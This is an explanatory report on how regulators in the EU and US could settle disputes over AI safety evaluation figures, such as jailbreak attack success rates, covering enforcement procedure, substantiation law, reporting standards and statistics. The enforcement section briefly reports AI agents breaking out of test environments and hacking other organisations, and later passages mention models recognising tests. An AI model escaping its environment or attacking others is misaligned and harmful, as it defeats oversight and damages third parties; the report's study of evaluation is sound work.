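The developer may object in writing that an expert does not meet the legal criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this, if the expert's circumstances change so much that their independence is in serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. A plausible suspicion of bias would probably not be enough to end the appointment, but the developer could still raise it later as a reason to give the expert's results less weight.

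### Preliminary findings and the reply

An evaluation does not by itself lead to a penalty. If the Commission is considering a fine, it can open proceedings, and it must then send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to answer them. The Commission must allow at least 21 days for the reply. It may extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons before it passes, and it can ignore anything that arrives late.

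The developer replies in writing, and the regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. The main text can be up to 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, or close to 40,000 words. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so the developer could attach transcripts or the results of a new test.

Time is likely to be a bigger constraint than space. Twenty-one days include at most 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the code. A developer could easily rerun an automated test before the deadline, but recruiting skilled attackers and grading their work would be much harder.

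Once it has the preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential details removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists or technical experts working for the developer normally see the full, unredacted file, but they may not pass on what they read. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end.

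Technical experts' access to the file is important because a lawyer reading a test log would probably miss a broken grader or a harness that cut off the model's answers. The developer's own engineers know the system best, but they are allowed to see only the redacted version. The outside experts have one week to ask the Commission for a version they can share with the developer, or for permission to bring in more outsiders. The Commission grants these requests only in exceptional cases, when the extra access is indispensable to the developer's reply.

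The developer cannot see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The regulation does not specify whether the raw logs of an official test count as internal documents. If they do, and the findings do not mention them, the developer might have to dispute a score without being able to regrade the responses it was based on.

### Interim measures, fines and the Court

The Commission can sometimes act before the developer replies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach. A disputed score could matter most at this stage, because the developer is guaranteed 21 days to reply only to the later preliminary findings.

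Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, withholding information, supplying misleading information, ignoring measures the Commission has required, or refusing access to a model. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

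The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission may make them binding. If the Commission finds no grounds for a penalty, it closes the proceedings. It can reopen them if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

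The Commission chooses the testers, writes the findings and decides on the fine. The main outside check is the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, though such a case can take years. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in court doesn't count toward these limits.

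### The chatbot dispute before the Commission

Suppose the invented chatbot runs on a systemic-risk model and its developer has signed the code. A company that sells a tutoring app built on the model reads the outside experts' paper, which reports a figure of 22%, and complains to the AI Office.

The AI Office asks the developer for its test items, grading rules and logs. These show how the developer got 4% but not how well the safeguards would work against experts, so the Commission demands access to the model and appoints three testers. The developer objects to one of them, who did contract work for a competitor eight months earlier. The Commission decides that the contract was small and unrelated, and keeps the tester.

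The testers then try each method of attack on the other side's requests. The developer's program gets through on 15 of the experts' 300 requests (5%), and skilled attackers get through on 40 of the developer's 200 (20%). Most of the gap between 4% and 22% therefore seems to come from the attackers rather than the requests.

In its preliminary findings, the Commission points out that the developer's own risk scenario included trained attackers, but the developer tested only with an automated program. It provisionally concludes that the evaluation was inadequate.

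The developer's outside technical expert reads the transcripts and argues that 10 of the 40 successes gave the attacker nothing useful. Without them, the rate would be 15%. The developer adds that its real product suspends accounts after repeated dangerous requests, which the testers' access did not account for.

The Commission could accept the regrading and still fine the developer for failing to test against the attackers in its own scenario. It would not need to decide whether the true rate was 15%, 20% or 22%, and the developer's 4% would remain an accurate result for the test it had run. The Commission could also close the case if it decided that the account suspensions made the risk acceptable, even though the 22% was a sound measurement of the chatbot without them. If the developer settled by committing to stronger filters, all the figures would soon be out of date. If the developer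 had refused access at the start, the Commission could have fined it without testing anything.

The exact rate would matter more if the developer had set a measurable limit. If it had told the AI Office that it would release the chatbot only if fewer than 10% of requests got through, the Commission would have to decide whether the rate was below 10%. Even then, 15% and 22% would lead to the same answer, because both are above the limit.

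The outside experts might learn little from the case. The developer may use documents from the file only in these proceedings and related ones, so it could not publish the Commission's transcripts to rebut the experts. The regulation also gives the experts no right to see the file or to get a ruling on their paper.

### Enforcement so far

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies under the closest public scrutiny. So far it has only requested information. The AI Office sent the first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties.

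The most prominent requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Asking about external evaluation does not mean that the Commission is disputing a particular score.

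Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This implies that the Commission had not begun an official test of either company's models over the incidents.

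Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to both companies' incidents, which happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act does not cover models at that stage, the Commission might be unable to investigate a disputed evaluation of an unreleased model. Enforcement can also be delayed for older models, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

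### Grading the evaluators

The code requires evaluators to be "adequately qualified" and independent, and the AI Office is still working out how to judge this. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the aim as a system for scoring evaluators on both qualities. Evaluators should know the field of risk, be skilled at testing and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants were generally positive but asked for clearer criteria, including for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

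A scoring system for evaluators could help in disputes about evaluations. Currently, a developer can hire a weak evaluator and present its result as independent confirmation, and the AI Office has no published scale for rating evaluators. But if a scale were so demanding that very few organisations qualified, more developers could say they had searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, and so use the code's second exemption.

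The next workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover evaluators embedded in a company. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks whether a regulator should grade these evaluators, what they should be free to publish, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay their reports. It also asks how to resolve disputes when an evaluator wants to widen the scope of an assessment partway through.

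## United States law: false claims, disclosure duties and audits

American regulators have no general power like the European Commission's to demand access to a model and test it. But they have long enforced rules against companies that advertise numbers they can't support, and they have begun to apply those rules to AI products. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones.

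### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The agency has held since the 1970s that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before it makes the claim, a requirement known as the substantiation rule.

In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC explained how much evidence advertisers need for their claims. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, for example by writing "tests show", must have at least that level. Otherwise, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable.

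Under this rule the FTC can win by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence when it published its figure, without establishing the true figure. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report on similar grounds, but it could only publish its opinion, while the FTC can order a company to stop making a claim.

The FTC's factors would be hard to apply to AI safety. A false claim that a model can't help build a weapon could do great harm, which is a reason to demand strong evidence, but thorough tests are expensive. Experts also disagree about how much testing is reasonable.

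### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool meant to detect text written by AI, and advertised it as over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time, according to the agency.

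The Federal Trade Commission's press release attributed the 53% to "independent testing", but its published analysis of the settlement doesn't name the tester or give a sample size. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) calls the result barely better than a coin toss. A detector that catches 53% of AI text is barely better than a coin toss if it also flags half of all human writing, but much better if it flags none.

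The 98% figure may have been accurate for academic text. If so, both figures were right, and they differed because the testers used different kinds of text. The FTC objected that Workado had applied the higher figure to everything. According to the complaint, Workado had neither trained the model nor checked how it performed on the text its customers submitted. CyberScoop reports that the company had taken the model from Hugging Face, where anyone could download it.

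Workado settled, so no judge ruled on either number. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved the final order 3–0. Workado may not advertise how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the agency compliance reports. The proposed order also required it to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. None of the provisions the FTC described requires a payment. Most last for 20 years, and a company that violates a final FTC order can face civil penalties.

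### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled a similar case with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for doctors and nurses. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries.

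Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the model. Texas considered the figures "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, and alleged that advertising them might have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The state did not publish its own rate.

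A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, Pieces would need about 300,000 outputs in a row without a severe hallucination to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Somebody with medical knowledge would have to check each one against the patient's record. If the company's rate is per summary, 5.4 million summaries could contain up to 54 severe errors, but they could contain many more if it is per sentence.

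To address that ambiguity, the settlement requires Pieces to explain the meaning and calculation of any such metric it advertises, or to hire an independent auditor to substantiate the figure. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) explains, but Pieces paid none.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". It also said that the agreement lasts five years, but that the state can cancel it after one if the company asks. The dispute therefore ended without establishing whether the rate was accurate, though hospitals could find out from the company's later advertising what the rate measured.

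### Whether the rule covers a system card

Workado and Pieces made their claims in marketing. A system card is a technical document, free to read and written partly for researchers and governments, so a developer could argue that it isn't advertising. That argument might not protect the developer from the FTC, because Section 5 covers deceptive practices of any kind. The FTC has brought many cases over false statements in privacy policies, which aren't advertisements either.

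The FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. A bank choosing a model to read its customers' emails would probably care about the attack success rate for prompt injection. It is less clear that a customer would choose a chatbot because of its score on a test of biological weapons knowledge. A figure from the system card is plainly marketing when the developer repeats it on a sales page.

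A conclusion such as "adequately safeguarded" is harder to challenge than a score such as "our attack program succeeded on 4% of requests", because the conclusion is a judgement rather than a statement that is either true or false. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court considered a journal article that reported lower death rates among premature babies given one company's lung drug than among those given a rival's. The rival sued for false advertising, arguing that the authors had left out important data on how long the babies stayed in hospital. The court rejected the claim, holding that a scientific conclusion can't be false advertising if the authors drew it from genuine data, described their data and methods accurately, and wrote on a question that scientists still dispute.

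A developer could cite this ruling to defend a contested safety claim, especially if it had described its test fully. The comparison is imperfect because a system card usually has no outside peer review and comes from the company selling the product. Still, the ruling suggests that American courts will be reluctant to decide which of two honest research teams is right. It would not protect a developer that invented results or described an automated attack as a test by human experts.

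Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but the agency decides whether to investigate, and private parties can't sue under the FTC Act. A rival developer can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law used in the *ONY* case, if a false claim cost it sales or damaged its reputation. Customers who lost money can often sue under state consumer law. An outside researcher who only got a different result usually can't sue under either law.

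### State laws on frontier developers

The California, New York and Illinois laws remove much of the doubt about system cards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The statute expressly allows them to do this in a system card.

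The law doesn't require the developer to publish test items, logs, grading rules or margins of error, so a summary can leave out most of what someone would need to replicate the evaluation. The developer may also redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it.

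SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This standard is easier on developers than the FTC's. The FTC can act against a claim because the company had too little evidence for it, even if nobody knows whether the claim is true. California must show that the statement was false or misleading, and a developer that honestly relied on a respectable but flawed test may escape liability. A published replication could still change what is reasonable. A developer that has read a careful paper showing a 22% attack success rate will find it harder to justify repeating "adequately safeguarded" without an explanation.

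The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further, to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The law would not cover an exaggerated claim about sycophancy or ordinary fraud. It also would not cover claims about a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the model was.

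New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and a similar rule against false statements. However, it requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days. Each state's attorney general enforces its law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

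An outside researcher cannot sue for these penalties in either state, but can send evidence to the attorney general, who may investigate. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, though a disagreement over a benchmark would not normally qualify. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report violations or grave dangers to the authorities. Such an employee might know that the company left an unfavourable test out of its system card, which an outsider could not discover by trying to replicate the published results.

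Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. How much the audits help with disputed scores will depend on whether auditors rerun tests or only confirm that the company ran them. The developer hires the auditor, so an outside researcher can't start an audit to answer a particular question.

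Other governments may also require audits. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California wants mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

### Three bills in Congress

The White House is moving faster than Illinois. Its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also compare the three main federal bills on frontier AI, none of which was law in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

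| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Who would test | Main power over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Introduced in July; revised in November | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
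| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. Under the July version, summarised in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which they could redact for reasons such as trade secrets and national security. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department would license verification organisations. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, these organisations would judge whether a developer's safety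 framework was adequate, which is a broader question than whether the developer had followed it.

The July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The draft it came from went further, and Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that that draft's effect on state laws outweighed its benefits. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

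Only the SAFE AI Act would routinely give the regulator test results of its own. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. CAISI would no longer need a developer's permission for access. If a system card reported a 4% attack success rate and the government's evaluators got 15%, the regulator would have both sets of logs and could look for the cause. Under the other two bills, the regulator would rely on licensed private organisations. These could also produce a second result, but the regulator would have to trust their work or find a way to check it.

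The SAFE AI Act would also bring civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three, but their main criticism is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, so for over a year the Commerce Secretary might have to decide, without the evaluators meant to inform the decision, whether to halt a model.

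SAFE is also the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Safety statements to investors

Federal securities law forbids developers with publicly traded shares, such as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to mislead investors about important facts. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors who bought or sold shares can sue over a false or misleading statement. Both must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Investors must also show that the statement caused their losses.

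Securities law can cover a safety claim made outside a financial report. In the *Carter-Wallace* case, investors sued a drug company over its medical journal advertisements for an epilepsy drug that turned out to cause fatal blood disorders. A federal appeals court ruled in 1998 that such technical advertisements could be covered because market analysts might rely on them. By the same reasoning, a system card could be covered if analysts use it to judge whether a model will sell or run into trouble with regulators. But the investors lost in 2000 because the court found they had not shown that the company knew of the danger, or recklessly ignored it, when it ran the advertisements.

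Two Supreme Court decisions bear on disputed test results. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court held that evidence of a product's harmful effects can be important even if it is not statistically significant. A developer therefore can't assume it may ignore a small outside test with worrying results. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents companies file when they sell shares, the Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it. The statement "We believe our safeguards are adequate" might mislead if the filing didn't mention that the company's own experts had just broken them.

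The cases about AI so far mostly concern claims about what a product can do. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company, had misled investors about its voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for most orders. Tesla investors accused the company of overstating the safety of its driver-assistance software, and a federal judge in California dismissed their suit in 2024. No court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier developer misled investors with a safety evaluation.

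An outside researcher who owns no shares can't bring an investor's lawsuit, but can send the SEC a tip. The SEC's whistleblower programme accepts original analysis of public information, and pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. A researcher who tries to replicate an evaluation could therefore earn a reward, but the SEC decides whether to open a case.

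### The chatbot dispute in American law

Suppose the outside experts send their 22% result to the FTC. The agency can demand the developer's records, and the log of the automated test supports the 4% in the system card. But the developer also claims on its sales page that the chatbot "blocks 96% of attacks", and it never tested the chatbot against human attackers. Even if the FTC thought the experts' 22% was too high, it could order the developer to stop making this broader claim until the developer has evidence for it.

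California's attorney general would first have to establish that the claim concerned catastrophic risk, which it might if the dangerous requests were about nerve agents. The developer would reply that it had relied in good faith on a standard test. That defence would be much weaker if the attorney general found an internal message showing that the developer's staff had bypassed the model's safeguards on 20% of requests a month before the system card came out.

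The same message would be just as useful to investors. If the share price fell when the experts published their paper, investors could sue. If their suit survived an early motion to dismiss, the court could order the developer to hand over its logs and emails, which few outsiders could get any other way. The two sides would then hire expert witnesses to argue about the grader and the choice of requests.

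Even so, a trial might not produce a ruling on the right attack success rate. The jury would need to decide whether the company knowingly misled investors, and it could do that from the internal message alone. The court would probably keep the most sensitive logs confidential, so other researchers could not use them to explain the gap. If the developer settled, as Workado and Pieces did, it could keep defending its 4% figure against the experts' 22%.

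## What regulators could require before a safety claim counts

Regulators can already act against a developer that makes a safety claim without proper evidence, but their rules don't specify how much evidence a particular claim needs. Several organisations have drawn up lists of what testers should report. A regulator could start from these lists, then add rules on who reruns a test and what happens when two results conflict.

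### What the existing lists cover

The most detailed list covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the model's capabilities were elicited, the model's results, a baseline such as human experts' scores, and the developer's conclusions. A system card gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum.

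McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In a sample answer, an imaginary developer uses a multiple-choice laboratory test on which science undergraduates score 60%. It decides in advance that a score below that level is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skills. A higher score would only lead to more testing.

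In January 2026, the American institute CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to tests that software can grade. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. Smith (2026) notes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI advises evaluators to report error bars and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The Canadian guidance from ISED and the list in OpenAI's May 2026 playbook are shorter and apply to more kinds of test.

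| Topic | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | NIST (AI 800-2 draft) | ISED | OpenAI | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The dangerous ability and the threat scenario | The ability measured and the use of the result | The question and the context of use | Whether the claim concerns capability, safeguards or a comparison | Yes |
| System tested | Exact version and active safeguards | Test settings | Version, settings and prompts | Model, tools, harness and safeguards | Yes |
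| Effort | Elicitation techniques and number of runs | Settings such as attempts per item | Prompts and settings | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Mostly |
| Uncertainty | Error bars | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Confidence intervals for almost every test | Not on the list | All except OpenAI |
| Test items | Number of items and at least one example | Ideally, results for each item and transcripts | A description, with some items held back | Enough detail to show what the test covers | No |
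| Limits | What would prove the conclusion wrong; any disagreements | Claims that stay within the benchmark's scope | Caveats and conflicts of interest | Checks for cheating, refusals, leaks and test awareness | In principle |

A regulator could adopt the points on purpose, system and limits with little controversy. Error bars should also be easy to add, since evaluators can calculate them from the counts alone. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

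The main disagreement is over test items. STREAM's minimum is a single sample question, which helps readers understand a test but doesn't let them check the score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports releasing transcripts. In the customer service benchmark it uses as an example, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were AI agents' most common violation, which nobody could have learned from the final scores.

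All four lists concern reporting, and none requires a developer to let anyone rerun a test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a system card could meet their standard even if its tests were badly flawed, as long as readers had enough information to notice the flaws.

NIST is preparing more guidance. In July 2026 NIST released draft templates for public documents about AI systems. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task. (The announcement gives CAISI's name as CAISSI.)

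### How three system cards scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these cards before STREAM appeared, so the scores describe normal practice at the time rather than a failure to follow a known standard. For most tests, two analysts scored the card separately. The team then resolved its disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

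The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Claude 4's card met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Gemini's at most 5 of 19. All three companies failed the same seven criteria. For instance, none of the cards contained a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would accept that its conclusion was wrong.

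But each of the remaining 16 criteria was partly or fully met by at least one card, so developers could have improved their reports considerably by copying one another.

Some omissions could have misled readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version did not show o3's improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio published its recommended method only after o3's system card came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice.

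Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. On the virology test, though, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

Reporting still seemed poor a year later. In one registry's public results from June 2026, developers left out nearly all the basic settings needed to rerun a test, though these results covered every kind of benchmark, not just biology.

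### Results with and without safeguards

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which safeguards were active during a test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that developers should test each model with and without its safeguards and report both results.

Testing a model without safeguards shows how much harm it could do if someone broke its filters, retrained it or stole its weights. If a developer publishes only a low result from tests with safeguards, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability to do harm or the safeguards blocked it. The difference matters because the next model may be more capable but have the same filters. Readers may also think the product is more dangerous than it is if the developer publishes only a worrying result from tests without safeguards.

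Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are now old. They measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the filters, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
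| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying on knowledge alone, and o1 looks no different from Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance alone. With both figures, a reader can see that o1 would be a serious concern if someone stole its weights, while GPT-4o was already revealing much of its knowledge.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the four models without safeguards, so the harmless questions were only a substitute. They also did not try to break the safeguards with special attacks. Their findings therefore support reporting two figures more strongly than they support any particular judgement about the models.

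A developer might object that publishing a high score from tests without safeguards would advertise the model to criminals. At a minimum, Bowen and colleagues would accept a statement of whether the model exceeds a danger threshold that the developer set in advance. A regulator could ask for the full score in confidence. Outside researchers can't replicate that score because they can't get the model without its safeguards, so Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have access to that version.

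### Four grades of evidence

A regulator that wanted more than good reporting could require stronger evidence for stronger claims.

| Grade | What happens | Claims it should support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | The developer reports the purpose, settings, items, grading, counts and error bars | "In our test, 2% of the requests got through" |
| 2. Reproduction | A qualified outsider reruns the test and checks the grading | "This model scores better than our last one on the same test" |
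| 3. Replication | The outsider tests the claim with new items | "Our safeguards block 98% of prohibited requests"; "this model is below the danger threshold" |
| 4. Duty to answer | The developer has to explain or correct the claim if a credible result conflicts with it | Any broad claim that the developer keeps using after release |

The disclosure requirement would apply to every published safety result. Readers would still have to trust that the developer had counted correctly, so disclosure would support only a claim about the developer's own test.

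Having an outsider reproduce a result would catch miscounts, undisclosed settings and faulty graders. The EU's code of practice already lists an independent rerun as one way to show that a result is reproducible, but developers can offer other proof. The regulator should choose the outsider, who would need the right skills and enough access, and should have no recent contract with the developer.

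The case for using new items in grade 3 is partly statistical. As Princeton University notes, the AI 800-2 draft distinguishes two sources of variation in a score: a model may answer the same question differently each time, and another set of questions might be easier or harder. Rerunning the old questions measures only the first. A developer's claim to block "prohibited requests" covers requests that nobody has written yet, so testing it requires writing new ones.

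The outsider should also preregister the replication. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for evaluators to review and approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before setting up the model.

An outsider checking a claim that a model is below a danger threshold needs both new questions and the freedom to use a better harness and a larger budget than the developer did, because one well-documented success can disprove the claim.

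Claims about behaviour fit these grades less well, because a model that recognises tests may also behave well on new test items. Even a successful replication would support only a narrow statement, such as "the model did not sabotage its work in these 500 scenarios".

### A claim that safeguards block 98% of requests

Suppose a developer wants to state on its sales page that its safeguards "block 98% of prohibited requests". The claim covers requests in general, so it needs grade 3.

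The developer first files a precise version of the claim. This version defines a prohibited request by the developer's usage policy, counts one attempt per request, and covers only ordinary users with no skill in breaking safeguards. The developer also files its test requests, all the responses, the grading rules, the exact versions of the model and filters, and a result for the same requests with the filters off. In the main test, 24 of 1,200 requests got through, a failure rate of 2%.

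This result supports a claim of "about 98%", since the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from roughly 1.3% to 3%. To make the stronger claim of "at least 98%" with 95% confidence, the developer could have had no more than 15 failures.

The regulator appoints a testing organisation, whose staff rerun the 1,200 requests. They find that 29 get through, compared with 24 in the developer's test, a difference easily explained by chance. The testers then check the developer's grading. If they read 300 of the 1,176 responses marked as blocked and found no errors, the rest could still include about ten successful requests, enough to raise the failure rate to 2.8%. They should read all 1,176, which would take about 20 hours at one a minute.

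Next, the testers write new requests that fit the developer's definition. To decide how many they need, they calculate how many trials each side must run to tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 200 trials per side, the testers would miss a doubling of the failure rate almost four times out of five. If many requests were variants of each other and this doubled the standard error, each side would need four times as many requests. The testers write 1,200 varied requests.

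The regulator opens a review if the gap is statistically significant on the two-proportion test and the outsider's failure rate is at least one and a half times the developer's. In this case, a review would begin if 40 or more of the new requests (3.3%) got through. Without the minimum ratio, a very large test could trigger a review over the difference between 2.0% and 2.2%, which hardly matters.

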